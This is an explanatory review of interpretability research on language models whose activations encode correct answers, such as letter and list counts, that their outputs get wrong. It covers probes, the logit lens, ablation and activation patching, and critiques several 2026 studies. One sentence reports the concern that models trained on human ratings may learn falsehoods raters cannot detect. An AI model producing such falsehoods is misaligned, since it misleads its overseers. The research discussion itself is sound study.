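# Language models that encode the right answer but do not give it: robustness, evaluation and design

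## What it means for a model to encode an answer it does not give

A language model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, can contain the correct answer to a question even when the model gives a wrong one. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters how many times a letter occurs in a word. The Qwen and Gemma models without instruction tuning mostly answered "1" whatever the word. Yet a simple classifier could recover the correct count from activations in the models' earlier layers, even for words the models got wrong.

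A model's activations *encode* an answer when a simple classifier can recover it from them, whether or not the model uses it. The model *uses* the answer when an intervention on the activations shows that the encoded answer affects the output. The *encoding-use gap* is the difference between what a classifier can decode from the activations and what appears in the outputs. *Suppression* is narrower and means that some component of the model lowers the correct answer's score relative to the scores of other answers. A gap can exist without suppression, for instance when the information never reaches the place where the model picks its answer. These terms don't assume that the model has beliefs or is a speaker, unlike the common description that it "knows" more than it "says".

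### From a token to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and predict which token comes next. For example, the prompt "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" should be continued with 3. The model makes this prediction at the last token, "is", so that is the token to follow through the network.

An embedding step looks up a fixed vector for that token, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the initial value of the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. At this point the stream contains no information about the word "distribution".

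Each layer then makes two additions. The attention part consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head copies some information from the vectors at earlier positions into the vector at this one. That is the only route by which anything about the letters of "distribution" can get to "is". The second part, a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately and adds the result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a channel that does no processing of its own. Its content at any depth is a sum:

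residual stream after layer L = embedding + all that the heads and MLPs of layers 1 to L have added

Whatever one layer adds to the residual stream stays available to later layers unless another layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this cancelling in neurons and attention heads that seem to add the negative of their input.

After the last layer, a final normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size. The model then compares the vector with the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the vector and a row entry by entry and adding up the products gives that token's *logit*, its raw score. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and a decoding rule chooses either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or a random one drawn according to the probabilities. The model adds the chosen token to the text and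 repeats the computation for the next one.

### The measuring tools

A toy version of that last position is enough to show what the standard tools measure. Shrink the residual stream to three numbers and the possible answers to "1" and "3". Let the first number be the logit of "1" and the second the logit of "3", and let the unembedding give the third number no weight at all. Suppose that in the middle of the network the vector is (2, 3, 4), and that a late component adds (3, −1, 0), so that it ends as (5, 2, 4). The logits are then 5 and 2, and the model answers "1". (The figures are invented, and the toy leaves out normalisation.)

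The *margin* is the logit of one answer minus the logit of its rival. For "3" against "1" it is 2 − 5 = −3. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) notes that if the decoder may choose only between two tokens, the answer is just the sign of the margin. This makes it easy to miss errors that occur when the margins rank the questions correctly but are all shifted in one direction. For example, suppose four yes-no questions have YES-minus-NO margins of 6 and 5 where the truth is yes, and 3 and 2 where it is no. The margins rank the questions perfectly, but all of them are positive, so the model answers YES four times. The *threshold offset* is how far the margins as a whole are from the point where the answer switches, which is about 4 here.

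The *logit lens* applies the model's own unembedding matrix to an intermediate layer as if it were the last. In the middle of the toy network, it gives "1" a logit of 2 and "3" a logit of 3. At the end, "1" leads by 5 to 2, so the reversal happens late. The lens misses the third number at every depth because the unembedding does not use it. The lens can fail more broadly in real models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it does not produce plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and suggests that features may take a different form from layer to layer, so a layer the lens cannot read may still contain the answer.

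A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a frozen model's activations to predict some property. Suppose the third number in the activations is 3, 4 or 5 for training words with three i's, and −3, −4 or −5 for training words with one. A probe trained on those words learns that a third number above zero means three i's. It correctly classifies "distribution", whose third number is 4, although the model answers "1". This shows that an outside classifier can find the information in the activations.

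*Ablation* means removing a component's contribution and recording what changes. Setting the late component's (3, −1, 0) to zero leaves the vector at (2, 3, 4), so the model answers "3". A common variant replaces the contribution with the component's average output over many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider this slightly more principled because an activation of zero has no special meaning. The two variants can disagree. If the late component adds (3, −1, 0) whatever the word, its average is also (3, −1, 0), and substituting the average changes nothing. Zeroing tests whether the answer depends on the component being there, while averaging tests whether it depends on what the component does for this particular prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that other components sometimes compensate for a missing one. In one study the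 backup restored about 70% of the lost effect, so a component that had added 10 to a logit would seem to have added only 3 when it was removed.

*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of the model into another to see which of them change the output. Heimersheim and Nanda's example pairs "The Louvre is in" with "The Colosseum is in". The prompts share their grammar and their kind of answer, so a patch that changes the output must have carried something about the landmark. Suppose the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" is +6 in the Louvre run and −6 in the Colosseum run, and that copying one layer's MLP output from the first run into the second moves the difference to +3. Datta and colleagues score such a patch by the share of the distance it covers:

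share restored = (patched − unpatched) / (source − unpatched) = (3 + 6) / (6 + 6) = 0.75

A negative share means that the copied activation pushed the output the wrong way. Copying from a run that gives the right answer into one that does not tests whether an activation is *sufficient* to restore the answer, and copying the other way tests whether it is *necessary* to keep it. If an answer needs two components together, restoring just one does not bring the answer back, but breaking either one removes it. If two components duplicate each other, restoring either one is enough, and breaking just one has no effect. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss parts of the mechanism.

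### Four claims that are easy to run together

"The model has the answer" can mean any of the following:

1. The activations encode the answer, at some layer and some token position.
2. The answer is available where the model chooses its output.
3. The answer affects the output.
4. The output is correct.

Each of these conditions can hold while the next one fails. The activations at the word "distribution" may encode the count without any attention head carrying it to "is". Datta and colleagues found a partial loss of this kind in Qwen2.5-3B, where probes read the count with over 80% accuracy at the word's last token and below 80% at the position that produces the answer. Information can also reach that position without affecting the output. In the toy example, the third number is in the vector that the unembedding multiplies, but changing it from 4 to −4 would alter no logit. Finally, information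 can affect the logits without changing the answer. If the count raises the logit of "3" from 0 to 2 while the logit of "1" is 5, the margin improves from −5 to −3, but the model still answers "1".

A correct output does not imply any of the rest. A model that answers "1" to everything scores 33% on a test split evenly among counts of 1, 2 and 3, and on the items it gets right, its output is the same as that of a model that counts.

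Availability comes in degrees. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 candidate conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered YES to all 1,200. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96 (the AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The margin between the model's YES and NO logits, which can be read without a probe, reached 0.89. Most of the verdict was therefore available in the scores from which the model chooses its answer. Whether the verdict "affected the output" depends on whether "output" means those scores, which varied with validity, or the answer, which was always YES.

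### Where the idea came from

The early papers mostly established the first claim, and one went on to establish the third. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, searched activations, without using labels, for a direction along which the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one. Answers read from this direction were 71.2% accurate on average, against 67.2% for the models' calibrated outputs. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier on hidden layers to tell true statements from false ones. On topics absent from its training, its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, reported a 40% difference between probe accuracy and generation accuracy in LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA,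 a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They then shifted activations along "truthful" directions during inference, a technique now called *steering*, and raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a tuned version of LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

The 40% figure is hard to interpret because the probe scored answers it was given, while the model had to produce its own. Researchers also disagree about what such probes detect. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance, and *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge rather than truth.

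Azaria and Mitchell also gave three reasons why a model might generate a statement that its own activations mark as false, and none of them involves suppression. First, a model commits to one token at a time. After "Pluto is the smallest", few true continuations remain, and a March 2023 version of GPT-4 continued by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, when it is the second largest. Second, a true answer may have many phrasings that divide its probability between them, so that a single false phrasing is more probable than any one of them. Third, random sampling sometimes selects a poor token.

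### What training on outputs constrains

The usual training objectives score only the model's output. In pretraining, the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With toy logits of 5 and 2, the model gives "3" a probability of about 5%, so if the text continues with "3", the loss is about 3. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the second number and lower the first. The third number can be 4, 0 or −4 without changing the loss, so at this point training does not push it in any direction.

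Training changes earlier layers only through their effect on the final probabilities. If carrying the count from the third number into the second would lower the loss, training can produce a model that does this. It can also produce a model that guesses and is right often enough, since two models that reach the same probabilities by different means have the same loss. Tuning on human preferences, which usually comes later, does not directly supervise the internal states either, as Villuri and colleagues note.

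Azaria and Mitchell suggest that a model encodes answers it fails to give because truth helps to predict what comes next. A text that states that the sun orbits the Earth is likely to go on to describe this as an old misconception, whereas a text that states that the Earth orbits the sun is more likely to move on to the other planets. A model that encodes whether the statement is true predicts both texts better. The same reasoning would apply to letter counts, which could help to predict rhymes, abbreviations or spelling in text unrelated to counting. A model could therefore learn to encode an answer because it helps with some predictions, but still fail to give that answer when asked for it.

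Training directly pushes a model toward correct answers only to the extent that the training targets are correct. Burns and colleagues point out that a model trained to imitate human text may learn to repeat common misconceptions, and that one trained on human ratings may learn to produce falsehoods that the raters cannot detect. They attribute this to the training objective, not the model's capabilities, and infer that making models larger probably won't fix it on its own.

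### Why the difference matters

Suppose a model scores 50% on yes-no questions. If its activations contain nothing about the answer, changing how it chooses its output won't help, and fixing it requires other training data, more computation before the answer, or an outside tool. If the activations do encode the answer, further training on the same facts may be wasted, and a fix that takes much less effort may work.

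Villuri and colleagues further divide the second possibility into two cases. In the first, the margin ranks the answers well but the threshold is wrong, so moving the threshold should be enough. For the YES-only model, fitting one number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the second, a probe finds the answer but the margin does not, and they predict that no such correction will work without access to the model's internals. They also observed the missing-answer case, in a task where models had to track an ant's moves across a grid. On long paths, the margin reached an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so there was almost nothing to recover. These results come from models of at most 8 billion parameters on artificial tasks. A weak probe also shows only that a linear classifier found little, since the answer could be encoded in a form that such a classifier cannot read.

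## Two counting failures traced to late layers

In spring 2026, two preprints reported counting failures that seem to arise in the last few layers of small open models. Datta and colleagues asked models how often a letter occurs in a word. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked how often a word occurs in a list. In both studies, probes recovered the count from the activations, and the logit lens showed a wrong answer becoming the top prediction in late layers. The evidence that late components cause the failure is weaker. Datta and colleagues never removed the components they hold responsible, and when Venkatesh removed one, this restored the right count in only a few cases.

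### Counting letters in a word

Datta and colleagues tested twelve models: Qwen2.5 (3 and 7 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion), LLaMA 3.2 (3 billion) and LLaMA 3.1 (8 billion), each with and without instruction tuning. They generated 10,000 prompts using words from WordNet and Wiktionary, with the right answers 1, 2 and 3 equally common. They ran each model once per prompt and counted its most probable next token as its answer.

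The models without instruction tuning scored close to 33%, the rate expected from guessing among three answers. Qwen and Gemma repeated "1", while LLaMA spread its answers almost evenly over the three counts. Most of the instruction-tuned models alternated between "1" and "2" and reached about 40%. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct kept answering "1" and did slightly better than the other tuned models. Datta and colleagues attribute this to most letters occurring only once in ordinary words, but that doesn't help on a balanced test, so the advantage must have another source. The models also did worse on vowels, on letters at the start or end of a word, and on words that the tokenizer splits into more pieces.

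The researchers trained a linear probe for each layer and letter, using 1,000 words per count and 1,000 words without the letter, and tested it on words outside the training set. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes on individual tokens identified the number of target letters in that token with over 90% accuracy in the early layers. At every layer, probe accuracy fell from above 80% at the word's last token to below 80% where the model predicts its answer, so the last layers cannot account for that part of the loss.

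These accuracies are hard to compare with the models' 33%. The probes had an extra class for zero, and the number of classes depended on the letter. A rare letter may leave only counts of zero and one, where guessing scores 50%. Longer words also tend to contain more of any given letter, so word length alone could raise a probe's accuracy. Datta and colleagues argue that they need no control tasks because a probe can't memorise words it has never seen. They are right about memorisation, but a probe could still use length to predict counts in unseen words.

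### Three measures and a worked example

To find where the right answer falls behind, Datta and colleagues used three quantities. The *logit difference* compares the right answer with the two most probable wrong ones, which in practice are the other two counts:

Δ = logit of the right answer − average logit of the two strongest wrong answers

The *probability gap* compares the answer the model gives with the right one:

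Δp = P(answer given) − P(right answer)

The *restoration score* applies the share restored from the Louvre and Colosseum example to Δ. An activation from a clean prompt is copied into a corrupted one, which has a different word or letter. The score is the share of the gap between Δ's corrupted and clean values that this closes, with Δ always measured for the clean prompt's right answer.

In an invented example, the prompt asks for the number of i's in "distribution", which is 3, and the model will answer "1". Just before the last layer, the logit lens gives logits of 2, 0 and 3 for "1", "2" and "3", and all other tokens have negligible probability. The logit difference is then 3 − (2 + 0)/2 = 2. The softmax probabilities of the three answers are 26.0%, 3.5% and 70.5%, so the probability gap is 0.260 − 0.705, or about −0.45.

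Suppose the last layer adds 2 to the logit of "1" and leaves the other logits unchanged. The logits are now 4, 0 and 3, and the logit difference falls to 1. The probabilities become 72.1%, 1.3% and 26.5%, and the gap rises to +0.46. The model answers "1", although the logit of "3" has not changed.

Now suppose that the last layer instead subtracts 2 from the logit of "3". The logits are 2, 0 and 1, the logit difference is 0, and the gap is +0.42. The gap is nearly the same as before, but the layer has now cancelled some of the evidence for the right count. Both cases are suppression in the relative sense, since the logit of "3" falls relative to that of "1" in each. A repair would have to remove a bias toward "1" in the first case and stop the layer from cancelling the count in the second. Comparing "3" with "2", the wrong answer the model does not favour, can separate the two cases. The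 lead of "3" over "2" stays at 3 points if the layer only boosts "1", but shrinks to 1 if the layer lowers "3". The probability gap ignores "2" except through the softmax, and the logit difference averages it with "1", so neither measure can distinguish the cases.

The restoration score example also uses the version in which the last layer boosts "1", where the clean run has a logit difference of 1. The corrupted prompt asks about "distance", which has one i, and ends with logits of 5, 1 and 0, so the logit difference for "3" is 0 − 3 = −3. If copying one attention head's output from the clean run raises the logit for "3" from 0 to 2, the difference becomes −1 and the score is (−1 + 3)/(1 + 3) = 0.5. If copying another head's output only raises the logit for "1" from 5 to 5.8, the difference becomes −3.4 and the score is −0.1.

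Datta and colleagues kept only pairs whose clean logit difference was above zero and exceeded the corrupted one by more than 0.5. The clean run in this example qualifies even though its answer is wrong, because the logit for "3" is higher than the average of its rivals' logits. A run with a logit of 2 for "3" and logits of 5 and 1 for its rivals has a difference of −1 and is excluded. The patching results therefore omit the prompts on which the model most strongly prefers the wrong count, and these most need explaining.

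### What the last layers do to the letter count

Datta and colleagues tracked the probability gap across layers on about 100 prompts that the model answered wrongly. In Qwen2.5-3B, they attribute about 4% of suppression to the MLP in the second-to-last layer, 9% to the attention heads in the last layer and 8% to the last MLP. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the last MLP accounts for about 7.5% and the last layer's attention heads for only 0.2%.

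A late rise in the gap is less informative than it looks. The sample contains only wrong answers, and the answer a model gives is by definition its most probable one, so the gap must end above zero. It probably also starts near zero, because the logit lens rarely gives digits much probability in early layers. In Venkatesh's tests, which include a tuned Qwen2.5-3B, the lens first predicted a digit at 75% to 88% of the network's depth. If so, the gap would open late even in a model whose activations contained no information about the count. Plotting the same curve for questions where probes find no encoded answer would show how much of the rise is specific to encoded answers.

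Datta and colleagues' wording also leaves unclear how much probability the right answer itself loses. They report that the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B raises the probability of the wrong answer by about 30%. If their 9% and 8% are increases in the gap between the two answers, the gap grew by 17 points, so the right answer must have gained about 13. For LLaMA-3.2-3B, where the wrong answer gained about 7%, the same calculation gives a loss of less than a point for the right answer. If the figures are instead losses by the right answer, its probability did fall.

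A model could also fail to output the right count without any component suppressing it. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, reports that the directions encoding counts are nearly perpendicular to the output matrix rows for digits, so the count has little effect on the digit logits.

Activation patching adds little support. No attention layer in Qwen2.5-3B restored the right answer strongly or consistently, and the mild effects, below 5%, were scattered over many layers. One head had a negative score of about 10% to 15%, which Datta and colleagues take as confirmation that attention in the last layer suppresses the count. But they label the head as layer 32, and Venkatesh reports that the same model has 36 layers. If Venkatesh is right, the head is not in the last layer and doesn't confirm what the lens showed there. Datta and colleagues also weight each score by its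 own size when averaging. A head that scores −0.3 at one position and 0 at nine others therefore averages −0.3, compared with −0.03 under an ordinary average.

The account of when the wrong answer starts to outrank the right one remains plausible. However, Datta and colleagues did not test whether the model would give the right count without the late components, and they did not test any repair.

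### Counting ten apples

Venkatesh did test removal, on a simpler task. The models had to count how many times the word "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times, separated by spaces. Three of the five instruction-tuned models got this wrong: Llama-3.2-1B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14 and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B answered 10. Venkatesh gave each model one prompt per condition, and each model gave the same answer for ten random seeds, so a reported accuracy of 100% means that the model answered one prompt correctly.

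Each "apple" is one token, so the task doesn't require the model to identify what is inside a token. Venkatesh also checked whether attention collapses onto a few copies of the word. Attention spread evenly over ten positions has an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30. The measured entropies averaged between 2.04 and 2.17, and they hardly changed when another word replaced one of the apples.

In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens shows no number as the top token until layer 13, where the top token is 12. It is still 12 after the attention part of layer 14, but after that layer's MLP it is 8, and it remains 8 to the end, with 10 among the five most probable tokens. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 is briefly the top digit at layer 11 and becomes top again at layer 22. At layer 24 it is replaced by 10, and it returns to the top after the MLP of layer 26. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the final switch to 8 comes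 at layer 24. Venkatesh bases the claim that a late MLP at 85% to 93% of depth overwrites the correct count on these final switches, which occur at 88%, 93% and 86% of depth. The range excludes layer 22 of Llama-3.2-3B, at 79%, although the MLP there also makes 14 the top digit.

The lens readings don't fit the word "overwrites" very well. In Llama-3.2-1B, the top digit entering layer 14 is 12 for every list length tested from 7 to 15. The MLP therefore replaces one wrong answer with another when there are ten apples, and a wrong answer with the right one when there are eight. In Llama-3.2-3B, the top digit entering layer 26 is 10 whether the list has ten, eleven or twelve items, so the correct reading for ten is weak evidence of a count. The true count could still be present in a form the lens cannot read, which the probe results are meant to show.

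Changing the format sometimes fixes the answer. With commas between the apples, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B both answered 10, while Llama-3.2-1B still answered 8. The evidence is firmer for Llama-3.2-3B. Line breaks and vertical bars also worked for it, and the layer-26 MLP, which had pushed the margin 1.75 toward the wrong answer, now pushed it between 2.1 and 4.1 toward the right one. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper's main results report that commas fixed the answer, but its appendix states that no delimiter did and that this matches the model's behaviour with commas. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the instruction in the comma prompts named the format, so the wording may have contributed.

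The type of word also matters. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 when it had to count ten copies of "cat", "the" or "X", as it did for "apple". It answered 10 for ten copies of the digit 1 or 0, and 9 for ten 7s. The correct answers for 1 and 0 are perhaps the best evidence that the model can count to ten in this format, because they don't depend on a probe.

### What happens without the MLP

If a late MLP overwrites a correct count, removing that MLP should restore the count. Venkatesh tested this in Llama-3.2-1B by replacing the output of layer 14's MLP with zeros. In Llama-3.2-3B, Venkatesh replaced the output of layer 26's MLP in separate tests with zeros and with its average output on lists of different words.

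| Copies of the word | 1B, intact | 1B, layer 14 zeroed | 3B, layer 26 zeroed | 3B, layer 26 averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In the smaller model, removing the MLP never corrected a wrong answer, and at eight copies it made a correct answer wrong. The model still answered 8 without the MLP at ten copies, the case in which the lens had traced the 8 to it. Venkatesh calls the MLP a necessary component whose removal only redirects the failure. The results for twelve and fifteen copies fit that description, but for nine to eleven copies the MLP isn't necessary. Other components may produce the same 8 or compensate when this one is missing.

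Results from the larger model support the hypothesis more strongly. The intact model answers 14 once the list reaches ten copies. When the MLP's output is replaced with an average, the model's answers rise with the length of the list and are never off by more than one. The replacement is the same for every list, so this variation must come from the rest of the network, and something related to the count therefore reaches the output once this MLP stops responding to the prompt. Still, of the lengths at which the intact model answers 14, the replacement gives the right answer only at eleven. Even that success is doubtful, because the average comes from lists of different words, and the intact model answers 11 when it counts ten different words. The average may therefore carry a preference for 11. When the MLP's output is replaced with zeros instead, the model again answers 14 at ten, twelve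 and fifteen copies, although the margin moves toward the right answer at every length.

In neither model, then, did removing the MLP make ten apples come out as 10.

### The count or the length of the prompt

The claim that these models encode the count correctly rests on probes fitted to very little data. For each layer, Venkatesh fitted a linear regression to activations from 13 prompts, one for each count from 3 to 15, and tested it by predicting each prompt's count from a fit to the other twelve. R² is the share of the variation in the count that the predictions explain, where 1 is perfect. In Llama-3.2-1B, R² exceeded 0.99 from the first layer on. At the layer where the wrong answer settles, it was 0.95 in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.98 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

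Every extra "apple" also makes the prompt one token longer, so a probe that reads the position of the last token would do just as well as one that reads the count. Venkatesh ran no control that varies the two separately. One such control would pad the prompts with different amounts of filler, which should make a probe for position fail but not a probe for the count.

The R² values in the earliest layers make the concern more serious. At the embedding, R² was −0.17, which is what guessing the average of the other twelve prompts every time would give (1 − (13/12)²). The probe therefore extracted no information there, as expected, because every prompt ends in the same token. One layer later the fit was almost perfect. A single layer is unlikely to have counted the apples, but one layer of attention could be enough to convey how far the last token is from the start of the prompt.

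Venkatesh also reports that in the middle and late layers of Llama-3.2-1B, the probe made smaller errors on repeated words, which the model miscounts, than on different words, which it counts correctly. He takes this to mean that the model encodes the count more clearly when its answer is wrong. But a probe for position could produce the same pattern, because lists of identical words differ only in length, while lists of different words also differ in content, which adds noise for any probe.

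This problem affects Datta and colleagues' results less, because an extra letter i does not add a fixed number of tokens to a word. They therefore have better evidence than Venkatesh that the count is encoded, though Venkatesh shows more convincingly what a late MLP does.

### Larger and newer models

In these two studies, scale helped models count items that are separate tokens but not items hidden inside tokens. Datta and colleagues conclude that going from 2 to 9 billion parameters doesn't help with counting the letters in a word, and they find the same late pattern in the larger models. Venkatesh finds that Qwen2.5 fails to count apples at 1.5 billion parameters but succeeds at 3 and 7 billion. The instruction-tuned 3B and 7B models appear in both studies, so the same models can count ten apples but not the letters in a word. Even their success with apples is fragile. When "banana" replaces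 the fifth apple, the right answer is 9, but the 3B model answers 10 and the 7B model answers 8.

A follow-up, *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026), tested seven instruction-tuned models of up to 72 billion parameters on counting the items in lists of 3 to 15 words. On lists of common words, accuracy within Qwen2.5 rose from 58% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 32 billion and 89% at 72 billion. Size alone does not explain the differences between families, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored only 47%. When the models were wrong, a probe still recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of cases, against about 7% with shuffled labels. Common words are mostly one token each, so here too a longer list means a longer prompt.

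Ait Hou and colleagues also tried to undo the late error by multiplying one late MLP's output by −0.5. In a first trial on eight failures of Qwen2.5-32B, this corrected six. Over all the failures on lists of 11, 13 and 15 items, with separate data for choosing the layer, it corrected 20% in that model and 25% in the 14B one. Gemma 2 27B also turns odd counts into nearby even ones, but its correction rate fell from about 69% on eight cases to 5.5% on the full set. In Qwen, the intervention broke more answers than it corrected (182 against 84). The drop from six in eight to one in five is a reason for caution about Venkatesh's results, which rest on single prompts. The difference between Qwen and Gemma means that a late MLP that causes the error in one model may not cause the same error in another.

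The evidence on letter counting in the most capable commercial models is mostly anecdotal. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) collects screenshots from November 2025 in which ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini fail on slight variants of the question about the r's in "strawberry", such as misspelled or made-up words. It also presents signs that developers trained recent models on the original question. In April 2026, the official ChatGPT account announced that the model could now answer the original question, and TechRadar (2026) reported that users got wrong answers when they asked about "cranberry". People chose these examples because the models got them wrong, so they show that errors still occurred but not how often. Newer models have also come out since.

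*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic results for eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. In its counting task, models give the length of a string rather than the number of times one letter occurs, but this also depends on information inside tokens. With four worked examples in the prompt and no reasoning before the answer, Qwen3.5 scored 70% at 2 billion parameters, 88% at 9 billion and 96% at 27 billion. Scale therefore helps on this task well within the range where Datta and colleagues found no improvement, though the models are newer and the prompts include examples.

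The tokenizer still matters. Without worked examples or reasoning, accuracy on English words fell from 98% for single-token words to 46% for words of six or more tokens, though words with more tokens are also longer. Letting the models reason first raised accuracy on the words of six or more tokens to 75%. Larni and colleagues measured only outputs, so we can't tell from their results whether the larger models encode the letters better or have stopped overriding a correct count that the smaller models also encode.

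## Testing whether a decodable answer is one the model uses

Venkatesh's probe recovered the number of apples almost perfectly, but it could have done so by reading the length of the prompt. A probe can also compute the answer itself from facts the model never combined. Even when the activations encode the answer, later layers might not use it. Carefully chosen data and comparison probes can rule out most shortcuts, but only an intervention on the activations can show whether the model uses the answer.

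### Encoded for which observer

Even a simple probe can compute an answer that the model itself does not compute. Suppose the activations at the end of "distribution" contain three separate numbers, which are the counts of the letter i in the tokens "dis", "trib" and "ution". A linear probe can add 1, 1 and 1 to get 3, even if no part of the model ever does this addition.

Shannon's information theory can't distinguish a model that has done the addition from one that has not. The prompt already determines the count, so it contains all the Shannon information about it, and no later computation can add any. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead measure information relative to an observer with limited means. Let V be the set of prediction rules the observer may use, for example all linear classifiers. Then

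usable information in X about Y = H(Y) − H(Y given X)

where H(Y given X) is the lowest average loss that any rule in V achieves when it sees X, and H(Y) is the lowest loss without X. The loss is logarithmic, as in pretraining. Xu and colleagues' example is an encrypted message, which contains everything about an opponent's plans but is useless to a reader who can't break the code. Decrypting it adds no Shannon information, but it creates usable information for that reader.

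The same thing can happen inside a network. Suppose the activations record two independent coin flips, and the answer is YES when exactly one of them is heads. No linear classifier can do better than giving YES and NO 50% each, for a log loss of 1 bit. The loss is also 1 bit without the activations, so a linear classifier gets 1 − 1 = 0 bits of usable information from them. A classifier that can also multiply the two flips predicts perfectly, so it gets 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the next layer computes the answer and stores it as a separate number, a linear classifier reading that layer also gets 1 bit.

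Whether an answer counts as "encoded" therefore always depends on what decodes it, which here is a simple classifier. The model's remaining layers may be able to use information that a linear probe misses, or be unable to use information that the probe decodes easily.

### Ruling out shortcuts

A probe can score well on new examples just because they closely resemble its training examples. Villuri and colleagues built their yes-no questions from 30 proof structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. A probe trained on a structure could learn what that structure's valid conclusion usually looks like. They therefore trained on 29 structures, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 30. They also chose the layer using only the training structures, since picking the layer with the best test score inflates that score. The probe still reached an AUC of at least 0.90 on every structure.

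A *control task* tests how much a probe can learn by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random. "Run" might always get tag 7, whether it is a noun or a verb in the sentence. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control:

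linear probe: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0

probe with a hidden layer: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The two probes are almost equally accurate, but the one with a hidden layer can learn nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang cut that probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy stayed at 97.2% and selectivity rose to 16.6.

Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps the probe there. So a drop in probe accuracy from one layer to the next does not necessarily mean that the model is losing the property.

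*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this kind of control for rewarding pure memorisation, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74% on the control, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels together with the probe, which penalises probes that need complicated rules.

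Random labels for words also can't test a probe on words it has never seen, since it could only guess their labels. Datta and colleagues' letter counts needed a control for word length instead. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a different shortcut, position in the chain of thought. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from the chain will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could use position alone to make better predictions. The control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which leaves position as predictive as before. The real probes beat the control by an average of 0.28 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen2.5-7B.

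For Venkatesh's apple prompts, the equivalent control would shuffle the counts among prompts of equal length. Prompts of equal length all have the same count, so shuffling would change nothing and selectivity would be exactly zero, whatever the model encodes.

A probe should also beat predictors that have no access to the model. On Villuri and colleagues' questions, the probe had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.76 for word overlap between premises and conclusion and 0.64 for a separate text encoder. The probe still reached 0.90 on 73 invalid conclusions that used essentially the same words as the valid ones. For the grid task, the researchers made each wrong endpoint the correct endpoint of some other path, and a probe that saw only the proposed endpoint scored exactly 0.50.

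A probe that predicts *whether* the model will be right, rather than what the answer is, can succeed by recognising easy questions, so it also needs a baseline for question difficulty. When models write free text, the visible answer can be enough to predict whether it is right. Villuri and colleagues matched the performance of their probes using ten surface features of the answer.

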